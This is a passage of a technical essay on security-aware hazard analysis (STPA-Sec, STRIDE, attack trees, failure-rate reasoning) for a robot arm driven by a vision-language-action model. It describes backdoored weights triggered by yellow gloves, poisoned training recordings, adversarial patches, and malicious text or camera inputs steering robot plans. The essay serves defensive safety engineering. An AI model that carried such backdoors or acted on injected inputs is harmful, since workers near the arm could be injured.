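The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned want to prevent. For the picking cell, L-1 is the injury or death of a person and L-2 is a failure to fill the warehouse's orders. The analyst then identifies hazards. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. "The scanner fails" is not a hazard because it is a cause, and including it would narrow the search too early. The analyst then negates each hazard to get a constraint.

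| Hazard | Loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The arm moves while a person is closer than its stopping distance allows | L-1 | The arm must not move while a person is that close |
| H-2: The arm or gripper traps a person and does not let go | L-1 | If the arm traps a person, somebody must be able to free them at once |
| H-3: The arm stands idle or delivers the wrong parts | L-2 | The arm must deliver the parts ordered |

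The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram of which people and components command which others and what information comes back. The table below shows the control structure of the picking cell.

| Who or what commands | Control action | What receives it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order system or worker | Text instruction | VLA model | Parts on the conveyor |
| VLA model | Motion target | Motion controller | Camera images, joint positions |
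| Motion controller | Joint movement | Arm | Joint positions |
| Safety controller | Stop signal; speed limit | Motor drives | Scanner signals |
| Technician | Zone and speed settings | Scanner, safety controller | Measured stopping distance |
| Supplier | New weights | VLA model's computer | Pictures and logs from the cell |

A wiring diagram of the arm would not show the items in the last two rows, but the technician and the intruder on the update server both act through them.

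The analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe: the controller may not give the command when it is needed, may give it when doing so is dangerous, may give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or may stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table has seven control actions, so there are 28 questions to answer. Six of the answers follow.

| | Unsafe control action | Kind | Hazard |
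|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The VLA model sends a motion target where a worker's hand is, while the arm is free to move | Given when dangerous | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | The order system sends an instruction before a worker clearing a jam has pulled back from the bin | Too early | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | The supplier's server delivers weights that the supplier has not tested | Given when dangerous | H-1, H-3 |
| UCA-4 | The safety controller sends no stop signal when a person comes within the stopping distance | Not given | H-1 |
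| UCA-5 | The safety controller drops the stop signal while a worker is still reaching into a bin | Stopped too soon | H-1 |
| UCA-6 | The VLA model keeps the arm still while the gripper presses a hand against the rim of a bin | Kept up too long | H-2 |

All six are dangerous whoever or whatever causes them.

### Putting an attacker into the scenarios

In the final step, the analyst examines each control loop and writes scenarios explaining how the unsafe command could occur. The feedback might be wrong or missing, the controller's rule might be bad, or something might change the command in transit. In STPA-Sec the analyst also asks who could deliberately cause these faults. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) gives examples of guide words that prompt such scenarios, including "tampered feedback" and "injection of manipulated control algorithm".

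In the printed-card scenario for UCA-1, the card stalls the arm until a worker leans in and removes it. The model's next target may then be where the worker's hand is. The builder derives constraint C-1 from this scenario: after anybody has been in the inner zone, the arm must stay stopped until a person standing outside confirms that the zone is clear.

In one scenario for UCA-2, an intruder uses a stolen login to the order system to queue an urgent order while a worker clears a jam. C-1 covers this case as long as no instruction can cancel a stop. The intruder can also type an odd character string that triggers a particular motion. The builder can block such strings by adding C-2, under which the cell assembles each instruction from a fixed list of parts and places and passes no free text to the model. The warehouse then loses some of the flexibility it bought the VLA model for.

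UCA-3, the model update, requires an intruder on the supplier's cloud server who swaps in weights with a backdoor, so that the arm heads for any yellow glove at the rim of a bin. The supplier's test pictures contain no yellow gloves. C-3 requires the VLA model's computer to load only files with the supplier's digital signature, and the supplier to sign only the file that passed its tests. This blocks the swapped weights but does not protect against poisoned training recordings, because the supplier would test and sign the poisoned model itself.

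The technician can cause UCA-4 by shrinking the inner zone. The same laptop may also hold the arm's automatic-restart setting, and changing that would cause UCA-5 and cancel C-1 even if the zones stay the same. C-4 therefore has to require that nobody changes any setting of the scanner or safety controller alone, and that somebody measures the stopping distance after each change before workers go in. An analyst who looked only at the VLA model would have written C-1 and missed that it depends on C-4.

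Altered image data can lead to UCA-6 by freezing the arm while the gripper is holding someone's hand. C-5 requires that any worker be able to open the gripper and push the arm away without the model. This conflicts with C-4, which denies most people control of the arm. The builder could resolve this with a release that lets workers open the gripper and move the joints by hand but gives no access to the settings or motors.

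In *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, Pereira, Hirata and colleagues look systematically for conflicts between safety and security constraints. They studied a revolving door with a metal detector, of the kind banks use. They derived twelve safety constraints with STPA and ten security constraints with a risk guide from the US standards institute NIST, and wrote them in the same format so that software could compare them. The software flagged a conflict between a safety constraint that the guard must unlock the door in an emergency and a security constraint that the door must never unlock in one. The researchers resolved this by treating the two lanes separately, blocking the way in and controlling the way out.

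### A controller whose beliefs nobody can read

STPA scenarios usually refer to the controller's process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. A reviewer could have read the Polar Lander's code, found the variable that stood for "landed" and traced it back to the leg sensors. The VLA model has no such variable. It may well encode whether there is a hand in the bin, but nobody can locate that information and check it.

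Analysts therefore have to write the scenario for UCA-1 in terms of inputs and outputs, rather than as "the model believes the bin is empty". For example, they could write that when the bin camera shows a gloved hand next to a printed card, the model sends a target within 10 centimetres of the hand. They can test this by running the model on many such pictures, but they can't explain why it is true, and the results don't show what the model would do with pictures they didn't try.

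In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method on this basis for policies that learn by trial and error. They applied it to a simulated drone delivering a package through a forest. Since they couldn't divide the policy into parts, they divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They listed unsafe control actions for obstacle avoidance, then searched for scenarios by experiment, varying the wind and the obstacles and recording what the drone did. Flying past a single tree, the drone succeeded in all twenty runs in still air, in 95 per cent of runs at a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. The researchers concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles of the size used in training.

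That conclusion seems generous. A policy that failed one time in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of completing twenty runs without a failure. In the still-air runs, the drone also came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, but those runs counted as successes.

The study has no attacker, which matters more than the number of runs because wind and sensor noise aren't chosen to exploit a policy's weak points. In the tests by Lu, Yu and colleagues, random noise did OpenVLA little harm, while a patch computed to make it fail almost disabled it. An analyst who searched for scenarios using only noise would have judged the model fairly robust. The picking cell's scenarios need inputs optimised against the model or, failing that, a constraint such as C-1 that holds for any input.

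Another way to deal with the black box is to analyse how it was developed. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to a learned highway-driving system, from the choice of training scenes to deployment. Their unsafe control actions include leaving certain merging manoeuvres out of the training environment. They too considered only accidents, but their approach also suits attacks. For the picking cell, the analyst can add the control action "the supplier accepts a recording into the training set" and mark it as unsafe when nobody knows who made the recording. The analysis then covers poisoned demonstrations, which C-3 left out. Kou and colleagues also analysed the model's internal modules one by one, which they could do because their driving system has separate perception, navigation and planning modules. A model like OpenVLA is not divided this way.

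### Attackers, secrets and data flows

Critics of STPA-Sec most often complain that it gives analysts little help in modelling the attacker. In *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) object that STPA does not capture an attacker's intentions or capabilities, and that STPA-Sec does not distinguish deliberate scenarios from accidental ones. They add an attack-defence tree, which starts with the attacker's goal and divides it into intentions. The analyst considers each intention for every element of the control loop (controller, actuator, process and sensor) and extends the tree down to the component flaw the attacker would exploit. The analyst then uses a profile of the attacker's skills and resources to remove the branches that the attacker could not carry out.

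Their example is a German steel mill where attackers got in through a phishing email in 2014, reached the production network and left the operators unable to shut down a blast furnace properly. The analysis lists ten unsafe control actions for the furnace's cooling and hot-air systems. Since the researchers already knew how the attack had gone, the example shows how the method works but doesn't test whether it would have found the danger beforehand.

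Profiles would save a good deal of work in the picking cell. The visitor can reach only the scene, and the technician needs no knowledge of machine learning. But profiles also reintroduce the guesswork about attackers that Young and Leveson wanted to postpone. If the analyst deletes a branch because no visitor could compute a patch, and somebody then posts a printable one online, the analysis will be missing an attack that a visitor could carry out. It seems safer to use profiles to decide which scenarios to work on first, and to keep the rest on file.

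STPA-Sec can also miss breaches of confidentiality. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, give the example of software updates for a car. An analyst would notice that the car might accept an illegitimate update, because that is an unsafe control action. The analyst could easily overlook someone secretly reading the update in transit, because this doesn't affect any command.

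Stealing a controller's files would matter little for safety in most machinery, but it matters for a learned policy because an attacker who copies the VLA model's weights gains white-box access. Without that access, the attack by Huang and colleagues on the ACT policy did no better than random pushes. The theft could therefore help an attacker cause UCA-1, so the analyst of the picking cell should list "an outsider obtains the weights" as a vulnerability, even though it corresponds to no unsafe command.

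STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, catches such cases. The analyst diagrams the system's data flows and checks them for six kinds of threat, whose initials make up the name. The table lists these threats for the link that delivers new weights and compares them with the results of the search for unsafe control actions.

| Threat | On the update link | Would the analyst find it through unsafe control actions? |
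|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false server poses as the supplier | Yes, under UCA-3 |
| Tampering | An intruder alters the weights on the plant server | Yes, under UCA-3 |
| Repudiation | Nobody can prove afterwards who loaded which weights | No |
| Information disclosure | Somebody copies the weights | No |
| Denial of service | Somebody blocks an update | Only if the update repairs a dangerous flaw |
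| Elevation of privilege | The file contains code that takes over the model's computer | Only if the analyst thinks of the file as a program |

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, applied STRIDE to a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. They examined six places where data enters or leaves a protected part of the system and traced three chains of attack to unsafe movement. In the first, a user types a malicious instruction. In the second, somebody places text or an altered image in front of a camera. In the third, an outside service that the language model consults might return a note that obstacle avoidance is suspended in a certain area. In the first chain, they found no component between the user and the robot that independently checks whether the plan is safe.

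The picking cell is better off in that respect because its safety controller reacts to where people are, regardless of the plan. The study excludes poisoned training data. Its evidence comes from attacks published by others, since the researchers did not test the chains on a physical robot.

STPA-SafeSec addresses a different gap, between the control structure and the physical equipment. Analysts add security constraints on integrity and availability, then map each control loop onto the physical components that implement it. The picking cell's control structure shows the stop signal as one arrow from the safety controller to the drives. A component diagram would also show the cell network that the safety controller shares with the VLA model's computer. An intruder on that computer may be able to send messages to the safety controller, which the safety case assumes can't happen.

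### Too many scenarios, and who writes them

Twenty-eight questions about one small cell are manageable, but larger systems produce many more results. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that analyses of helicopter operations or networks of self-driving vehicles produce up to a few thousand requirements, with no settled way to rank them. Leveson and Thomas say that every result traces back to a loss, so analysts can rank results by how bad that loss is. This barely separates the results for the picking cell, because five of the six unsafe control actions lead only to H-1 or H-2, which both lead to injury, and *UCA-3* also leads to injury. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a case study on electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, adds prioritisation to the third and fourth steps of STPA to deal with the volume of results.

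SAHARA, a method from the car industry, is designed to rank attacks. Analysts score each STRIDE threat on the equipment and knowledge it requires and the harm it could do, then combine the scores into a grade. They pass threats that endanger life on to the ordinary safety risk assessment. The technician's attack requires a laptop and inside knowledge, while a white-box patch requires a copy of the weights and an expert, so SAHARA would probably rank the technician's attack higher. The grade reflects how hard an attack is but does not estimate how often somebody will try it.

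The results also depend on who does the analysis. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, argue that makers of medical devices can manage the early steps of STPA-Sec because they know their product, but that many lack the security expertise needed to find unsafe circumstances and attack paths. Their tool does part of that work for devices that contain machine learning. It treats every connected component as a place where somebody could feed in false data, looks up known vulnerabilities in public databases, and uses language models to write attack steps.

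For five devices cleared by the US regulator, 63.2 per cent of the vulnerabilities the tool retrieved were relevant, and a language model acting as judge rated the attack steps 95.3 per cent accurate. These figures don't measure how many real vulnerabilities the tool missed. To find an attack that isn't in a vulnerability database, such as one using a printed card, the tool would have to rely on the general knowledge of attacks built into its prompts.

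An assistant like this is open to attack. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models for hazard analysis and finds, among other hazards, that a tampered system description could steer the result. If the picking cell's supplier sent the builder a description that deliberately left out the cloud server, the tool might miss UCA-3. A human analyst working from the same document could also miss it, but might ask how the weights reach the cell.

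### Comparisons of the methods

Leveson and Thomas report in their STPA handbook that, in many evaluations, STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and more, at much lower cost. However, Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, and the handbook gives no counts. Kou and colleagues rate STPA as high in cost and time, and fault trees and FMEA as low, but this rating is also their own judgement.

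Torkildson and colleagues do give counts for security. After using STPA and STPA-Sec to analyse a three-metre, 1:20 scale model of an autonomous boat, they added each of five threat-modelling methods in turn and counted the new threats each one revealed.

| Addition to STPA-Sec | New threats found |
|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases (descriptions of how someone could abuse a function) | 2 |
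| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
| Model of social relationships between the parties | 0 |

Most of the five threats from the data flow diagram involved missing encryption between components. When the researchers reversed the order and did the security analysis before the safety analysis, they found four more types of communication that needed encryption. They recommend analysing security both before and after safety.

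These are small numbers from one boat, and the same people did each analysis, so some of the later finds may reflect a better knowledge of the boat. Yu et al. reached a compatible result when they compared STPA-Sec with their own data-flow variant on a digital car key. The variant led them more directly to problems with information, though here too the inventors of one of the methods made the comparison.

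No such comparison exists for learned robots. Senczyszyn and colleagues study a learned policy but don't consider an attacker, Nagaraja and colleagues study attacks on a robot but don't use STPA, and Hallajiyan and colleagues apply STPA-Sec to learned models in medical devices. The boat study and the value of stolen weights to an attacker make it reasonable for the builder of the picking cell to combine STPA-Sec with a data flow diagram, but nobody has measured how much that combination would miss on a VLA-driven arm.

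### Constraints without probabilities

The analysis produces five constraints for the safety case, each listed with the unsafe control actions and attacks that led to it. It also produces test cases for the builder, such as leaving a card in the bin, stopping the arm and checking that it does not restart when a worker removes the card. The standards on malicious action cover how strong the protection behind each constraint must be, and the builder still has to fit the constraints into the argument.

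The 28 questions make it easier to examine the claim that the hazard list is complete, because a reviewer can see which ones have no answer. But Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method cannot guarantee that it finds every scenario, and an analyst who leaves a controller out of the control structure will ask no questions about it.

This analysis also doesn't produce a number to compare with the safety function's 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The builder can show that no one person can shrink the inner zone, but STPA-Sec gives no way to calculate how often two people will agree to do it.

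## Where failure-rate reasoning breaks down

To account for an attacker in the picking cell's safety case, the builder could estimate how often somebody will defeat the safety function on purpose. The builder would add that estimate to the function's PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and check that the total still falls within PL d. Whether that sum means anything depends on how engineers derive a PFH from contactor wear.

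### The assumptions behind a PFH

A manufacturer tests a batch of contactors and counts the failures. The builder turns the result into a failure rate and treats it as constant over the part's useful life, which assumes that a five-year-old contactor that still works is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, set out the conditions under which a constant rate is reasonable. Suppose a system handles a long series of inputs, and each one has the same small probability p of making it fail. With r inputs an hour, the probability of getting through t hours without a failure is very nearly

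e^(−λt), where λ = p · r

This still holds approximately if some inputs are more dangerous than others. It fails if the probability of failure drifts over time, or if each input depends strongly on the ones before it.

The builder needs further assumptions to extend a part's failure rate to a whole safety function and then to a fleet. The conditions of use must resemble the manufacturer's test conditions. Apart from a small allowance for common causes, a failure in one channel must not make a failure in the other more likely, and the same must hold between robots. These assumptions are reasonable for contactors, and a builder who doubts one can usually correct for it.

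### One attack on a thousand robots

Suppose the supplier has sold 1,000 picking cells, each running 4,000 hours a year with a PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Together they run 4 million hours a year, so the supplier should expect two dangerous failures a year.

Now suppose instead that the hardware never fails, but that once in 500 years, on average, somebody uses the supplier's remote-maintenance link to disable the safety function in every cell at once. That is 1,000 failures every 500 years, which also averages two a year. Each robot loses its safety function once in 2 million operating hours on average, so the PFH is the same too.

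| | Independent failures | One attack on all cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 45 |
| Chance of a year without any | 14 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| Failures in a bad year | 7 or 8 | 1,000 |
| Chance of ten years without any | 2 in a billion | 98 per cent |

For a worker who spends the year beside one cell, the average risk is the same in both columns, provided the attacker doesn't choose when to strike. A PFH describes the risk from one machine, so it can't distinguish two faulty cells a year from 1,000 in one afternoon. The supplier, the insurer and the local hospital would notice the difference immediately, and a technician who can deal with two faulty cells a year can't deal with 1,000 at once. If workers are within reach of the arm for a twentieth of the operating time, an attack while all the cells are running would leave about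 50 people next to an unprotected arm.

Ten years without an attack would prove almost nothing about the attack rate, because even if attacks came once in 50 years on average, there would be an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. The same period without an independent failure, however, would prove that the supplier's PFH was far too pessimistic.

Software bugs can also affect a whole fleet at once, as when every controller of one model mishandles the same date. But the conditions that trigger a bug usually arise at different times in different warehouses, so the supplier has a chance to learn from the earliest failure.

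Attacks through shared suppliers are common outside robotics. On 13 November 2026, one cyberattack on KARTE, an information distribution service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). Until that summer, business cloud providers had suffered fewer than 10 breaches a month. In November they suffered 52 of the 237 breaches in the survey. No safety function failed in these cases, but a robot supplier's update server, like Plaid's service, connects one provider to many customers.

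### Two channels and one password

The safety controller also has to stop the arm if it exceeds its speed limit, which should rarely be necessary. Suppose two channels monitor the speed, and each fails to act once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, they fail together once in a million demands.

Real channels share a building, a power supply and often a designer. Engineers therefore count a share of each channel's failures, written β (beta), as common-cause failures. If p is the probability that one channel fails on demand, then

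P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β) · p)² + β · p

If each channel fails with probability p = 10⁻³ and a fraction β = 2 per cent of those failures are common-cause, independent failures disable both channels with probability about 10⁻⁶, and common-cause failures do so with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵. The pair is therefore about twenty times more likely to fail than two independent channels. Making each channel ten times more reliable improves the pair only about tenfold, whereas it would improve independent channels a hundredfold.

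ISO 13849 lets the builder assume a β of 2 per cent if the design scores at least 65 points out of 100 on a checklist. The builder earns points by separating the wiring of the two channels, using different technologies in them and protecting them against overvoltage, among other measures. These measures defend well against heat, power surges and shared design mistakes, but a design loses no points if a single password opens the settings of both channels.

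Anyone with that password can raise the speed limit in both channels, and from then on they fail together on every demand. Let q be the probability that somebody has done this by the time the arm runs too fast. The probability that both channels fail is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵ + q. If q is one in 1,000, two channels are no better than one. The builder can't estimate q from the checklist or from data on the parts.

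Using different products in the two channels helps against some attackers. *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018) models an attacker who looks for an unknown flaw in each type of component and finds one with a fixed probability, independently of the other types. If that probability were 10 per cent, the attacker would have a 10 per cent chance of defeating two identical channels and a 1 per cent chance of defeating two different ones. The gain depends entirely on the flaws being independent, so a password shared by both channels would cancel it.

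A builder might also run two learned policies and stop the arm when they disagree. In clean tests, OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of LIBERO tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites failed 1.75 per cent. If these failures were independent, both models would fail in about 0.4 per cent of attempts. With the patch that Lu, Yu and colleagues computed on OpenVLA, the two models failed 99.5 and 94.25 per cent of attempts. Even with the least possible overlap, both would fail in almost 94 per cent of attempts. They might still disagree about where to move, but the builder could no longer multiply their clean-test failure rates to estimate how often both would fail.

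### Three million quiet hours

If nobody has failure data on the parts, as with a neural network, the builder can run the machine and wait for a failure. If the true rate of dangerous failures is λ, the probability of n hours without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/n. So after n hours without a failure, the builder can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Bayesian statisticians, who revise their degrees of belief as evidence arrives, get the same bound if they start by treating all rates as equally plausible.

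Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the least reliable end of PL d, therefore takes 3 million hours of operation, which is 342 years for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots running round the clock would reach that total in 125 days. But the VLA model's supplier sends new weights every few weeks, and each new set starts with no operating record. With an update every three weeks, the fleet runs 504,000 hours on each version. That bounds the rate at 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is good enough only for PL b.

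Even 3 million hours of testing show only what happens under the conditions that came up. If the weights contain a backdoor triggered by an unusual arrangement of objects, and that arrangement turns up by chance once in 10 billion hours, the test has a 0.03 per cent chance of revealing the backdoor. An attacker who knows the arrangement can set it up in a bin immediately. The backdoors that Zhou, Xiao and colleagues planted also stayed hidden until the trigger appeared.

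Test hours without a failure provide little evidence that a model has not been poisoned. If a supplier believes there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has poisoned its training recordings, ordinary tests won't change that estimate. A poisoned model passes them as often as a clean one, so by Bayes' rule the probability stays at 1 per cent, whether the test lasts three hours or 3 million. If the supplier instead runs a search that would find half of all backdoors and finds none, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent.

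### A rate that rose ninefold in six months

The builder could try to estimate the frequency of attacks from past incidents, as manufacturers do for contactor failures. Japan provides an unusually clear example of how such an estimate can become outdated, because companies there must report breaches of personal data to the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within days. The Commission (2026) published preliminary counts of the breaches that began with unauthorised access.

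| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The average of the spring figures gives an expected total of about 90 reports for the first 16 days of October, and at a constant rate a total above 120 would be very rare. *Double Trouble* (2026), an account of these figures by Nippon.com staff, links many of the breaches to AI tools that are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies.

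The count overstates the number of separate attacks, since a company and its contractor may both report the same one. It also covers data theft, and nobody has comparable figures for robots. Even so, an unchanged contactor's failure rate doesn't rise ninefold in half a year. A ninefold error in a PFH would amount to nearly one full SIL.

An intruder can also change the failure rate of a particular device. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a book chapter by Ladkin, gives the example of an electrical protection device expected from experience to malfunction once a year. An intruder reprograms it so that it malfunctions, a technician replaces it, and the next day the intruder does the same to the replacement. A hazard that the safety analysis accepted at once a year now occurs every day.

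Littlewood and colleagues argue more generally that security never has the fixed mix of inputs that reliability calculations need. Reliability engineers can assume that a system will meet roughly the same mix of inputs next year as this year, but attackers drop methods that have stopped working, learn about the system as they go, and invent inputs that neither they nor the owner had thought of at the start.

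### Measuring effort instead of time

Littlewood and colleagues still wanted to use probability. They argue that owners care about how a system behaves under attack, and that a grade for the safeguards its designers used doesn't reveal this. Their proposal is to replace time with the effort an attacker spends, because a system that nobody attacks could run for ever without a breach. Effort can include money, hours, skill and equipment. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

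R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends e. It corresponds to the probability of running for a given time without a failure.

Researchers have already measured the effort that some attacks on learned policies require. The black-box patch by Han and colleagues took about 205,000 queries, so the picking cell would probably withstand someone who could make only a few hundred before being noticed. But once the patch exists, another copy takes only a sheet of paper. Littlewood and colleagues anticipated this pattern, in which one breach makes many others easy and breaches occur in clusters.

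Littlewood and colleagues also asked whether an attacker's chance of success per unit of effort might be constant, like a contactor's chance of failure per hour. Suppose the engineering laptop has a four-digit code, and somebody tries the 10,000 possibilities at random without repeating any. The first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. After 9,000 wrong guesses, the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance. An attacker who learns from failure also has a rising chance, while one who tries the most promising ideas first and then runs out of them has a falling chance. The two tendencies may cancel out, but Littlewood and colleagues say that only experiments could settle it. Some attacks may also never succeed, however much effort goes into them, in which case R(e), the probability that the system survives effort e, levels off above zero.

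They suggested letting "tame" attackers loose on a real system to find out. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported a pilot experiment, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on measuring the attacker's effort and reward. For a VLA-driven arm, the equivalent would be to give a test team a copy of the cell and a budget, and record what they spent before the arm made a dangerous movement.

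Backdoors don't fit this scheme well, because the attacker spends the effort on planting the flaw before the cell is running and then needs almost none to trigger it. Littlewood and colleagues leave planted flaws out of their model and suggest separately estimating the probability that a system contains none. The supplier's 1 per cent for poisoned recordings is an estimate of that kind.

A builder who wanted a frequency per hour would also have to know how much effort attackers will spend on the cell each year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside. The builder can test and improve how well the cell resists a given effort, but the amount of effort depends on the rest of the world, and in Japan it seems to have changed a great deal between September and October.

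### Probabilities given an attack

Attack trees use a similar conditional probability. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) combines attack trees with fault trees and gives the example of an attacker who floods a drone with network traffic until it crashes into a person. The attacker has to identify the components that receive data and also generate the traffic, and the analyst gives each step a probability of success. If we assume, for illustration, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and independent steps, the flooding succeeds in 72 per cent of attempts.

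That figure applies to one attempt, and attackers can usually make several. When Huang and colleagues replayed their attack on a real arm, the knife turned towards a person in 4 trials out of 10. If the trials were independent, an attacker with three tries would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. So the builder has to state the number of tries along with the success rate, and that number depends on whether anybody would notice the earlier ones.

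Other researchers go further and include attack probabilities in the SIL calculation itself. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) adapts layer of protection analysis, which chemical plants use to work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk. It adds the probabilities of a direct attack on the safety system and of an attack that reaches it through the ordinary control system. The method usefully shows designers how a weak network raises the demands on the safety function.

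In the paper's sensitivity test, changing the probability of a direct attack by 0.001 changes the required risk reduction by about 15 per cent when the probabilities are small. Each SIL covers a factor of ten, so an error of that size would seldom change the grade. But the sensitivity grows near the limit of what the safety function can achieve, and according to the paper, the error in the probabilities must stay in the range of 0.001. Suppose a builder had put the annual probability of attack at 0.01 in April 2026, and it then rose by the same factor as the Japanese reports did by October. The true value would be about 0.09, making the error about 0.08, or 80 times too large.

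### An attacker who reads the risk assessment

Many security assessments in the United States have used the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

in which threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, examined methods that use it to set priorities for protecting infrastructure, and argued that they can misdirect the money. One problem is that the factors depend on each other. Suppose the engineering laptop in the picking cell is unlocked on a tenth of all days, and an attack comes on a tenth of all days. Multiplying the two gives a successful attack on 1 day in 100. But an attacker who checks the laptop first will attack only when it is unlocked, and will then succeed on 1 day in 10.

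The builder's risk estimate under IEC 62061 has the same flaw when someone is attacking the cell. The builder adds up points for exposure, for the probability of the dangerous event and for the chance of avoiding harm, as if these were independent. They are independent when the cause is a worn contactor, but an attacker who can watch the cell through its own cameras can trigger the event while a worker is bending over a bin, when the worker is both exposed and less able to avoid harm.

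*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that attackers may react to the assessment itself. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who knows the ranking may avoid the top two because the defender is ready for them and the bottom two because they seem too hard. The attacker would then choose the third, making the ranking wrong. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they rate most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would prove correct.

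A secret assessment can mislead too. In the main example, the attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has 60 per cent, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, protecting both targets lightly saves 576,000 lives on average, while the obvious choice of protecting target B heavily saves 540,000. The table extends these figures to expected deaths under three assumptions about what the attacker can find out.

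| Defender's choice | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, which here is protecting both targets lightly. The defender then doesn't have to guess what the attacker will learn. In the picking cell, the builder might face the same choice between securing the update server thoroughly and securing both the server and the engineering laptop moderately. An attacker can test a patch or a set of weights on a copy of the VLA model before acting in the warehouse, so the columns on the right are closer to the builder's situation.

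Game theory takes this approach further by replacing the probability of an attack with a description of what each side knows, wants and can do. The builder must estimate the attacker's reward and the owner's loss separately because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, the two are generally not the same. A visitor who wants to halt the warehouse gains nothing if the plan goes wrong and the arm injures a worker, but the owner still suffers that loss. Draeger and Hahndel (2017), in *Simulation-based Unified Risk Assessment for Safety and Security*, simulate the ways a system can develop and combine the results differently for accidents and for attacks. A natural choice would be to average over accidents and take the worst case among attacks the attacker is able to carry out.

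These models are good for comparing defences but less good at producing a number comparable to a PFH, because their results depend on the attacker's assumed goals and nobody can test a sample of attackers the way a manufacturer tests a batch of contactors.

### The case for leaving probability out

Some safety engineers think that estimating attack probabilities does more harm than good. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) exposes a flawed risk formula in a draft of IEC 62443-3-2 and warns against "pseudo-quantification". Citing a 2015 paper on probability and security written with Schäbe, Braband recommends against calculating IT security risks at all because the calculation is so complex. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) proposes a framework that aims to separate IT security from safety in both requirements and certification.

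Attacks also resemble failures that safety standards already handle without a rate. An attacker usually exploits a flaw in the design, software or settings, so IEC 61508 would class the resulting failure as systematic and set no target frequency for it. A safety engineer who demands a frequency for attacks is therefore asking for something they don't require for software bugs.

The conditions that trigger an ordinary bug occur at some natural frequency, so a bug that hasn't appeared in years of use is probably rare. But an attacker who finds the same bug can trigger it every day. Careful development still helps because it leaves fewer flaws to find, but a good service record is much weaker evidence of security than of safety.

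Ladkin's chapter argues against assigning probabilities to attacks, because an attack may depend, for example, on whether somebody with the means has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. Engineers can't estimate that probability, and it can change overnight while the machine stays the same. Ladkin instead grades what is possible on five levels. At level 1, nobody knows of the vulnerability. At level 2, somebody knows of it but has no way to exploit it. At level 3, an exploit exists. At level 4, there is also a way to get the exploit into this particular system, and at level 5 it is already there. The analyst pairs the level with the severity of the hazard.

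Attacking the picking cell with a patch on a printed card requires no change to the system. Ladkin's scale ends at level 3 for such attacks, and the card reaches that level as soon as somebody has computed a patch that works. Swapped weights with a backdoor reach level 4 once there is a way onto the update server, and level 5 when the cell has loaded them. The builder can often establish these facts by inspection, but may not know that somebody has a private exploit. The scale also doesn't show which of two level 3 vulnerabilities needs attention first.

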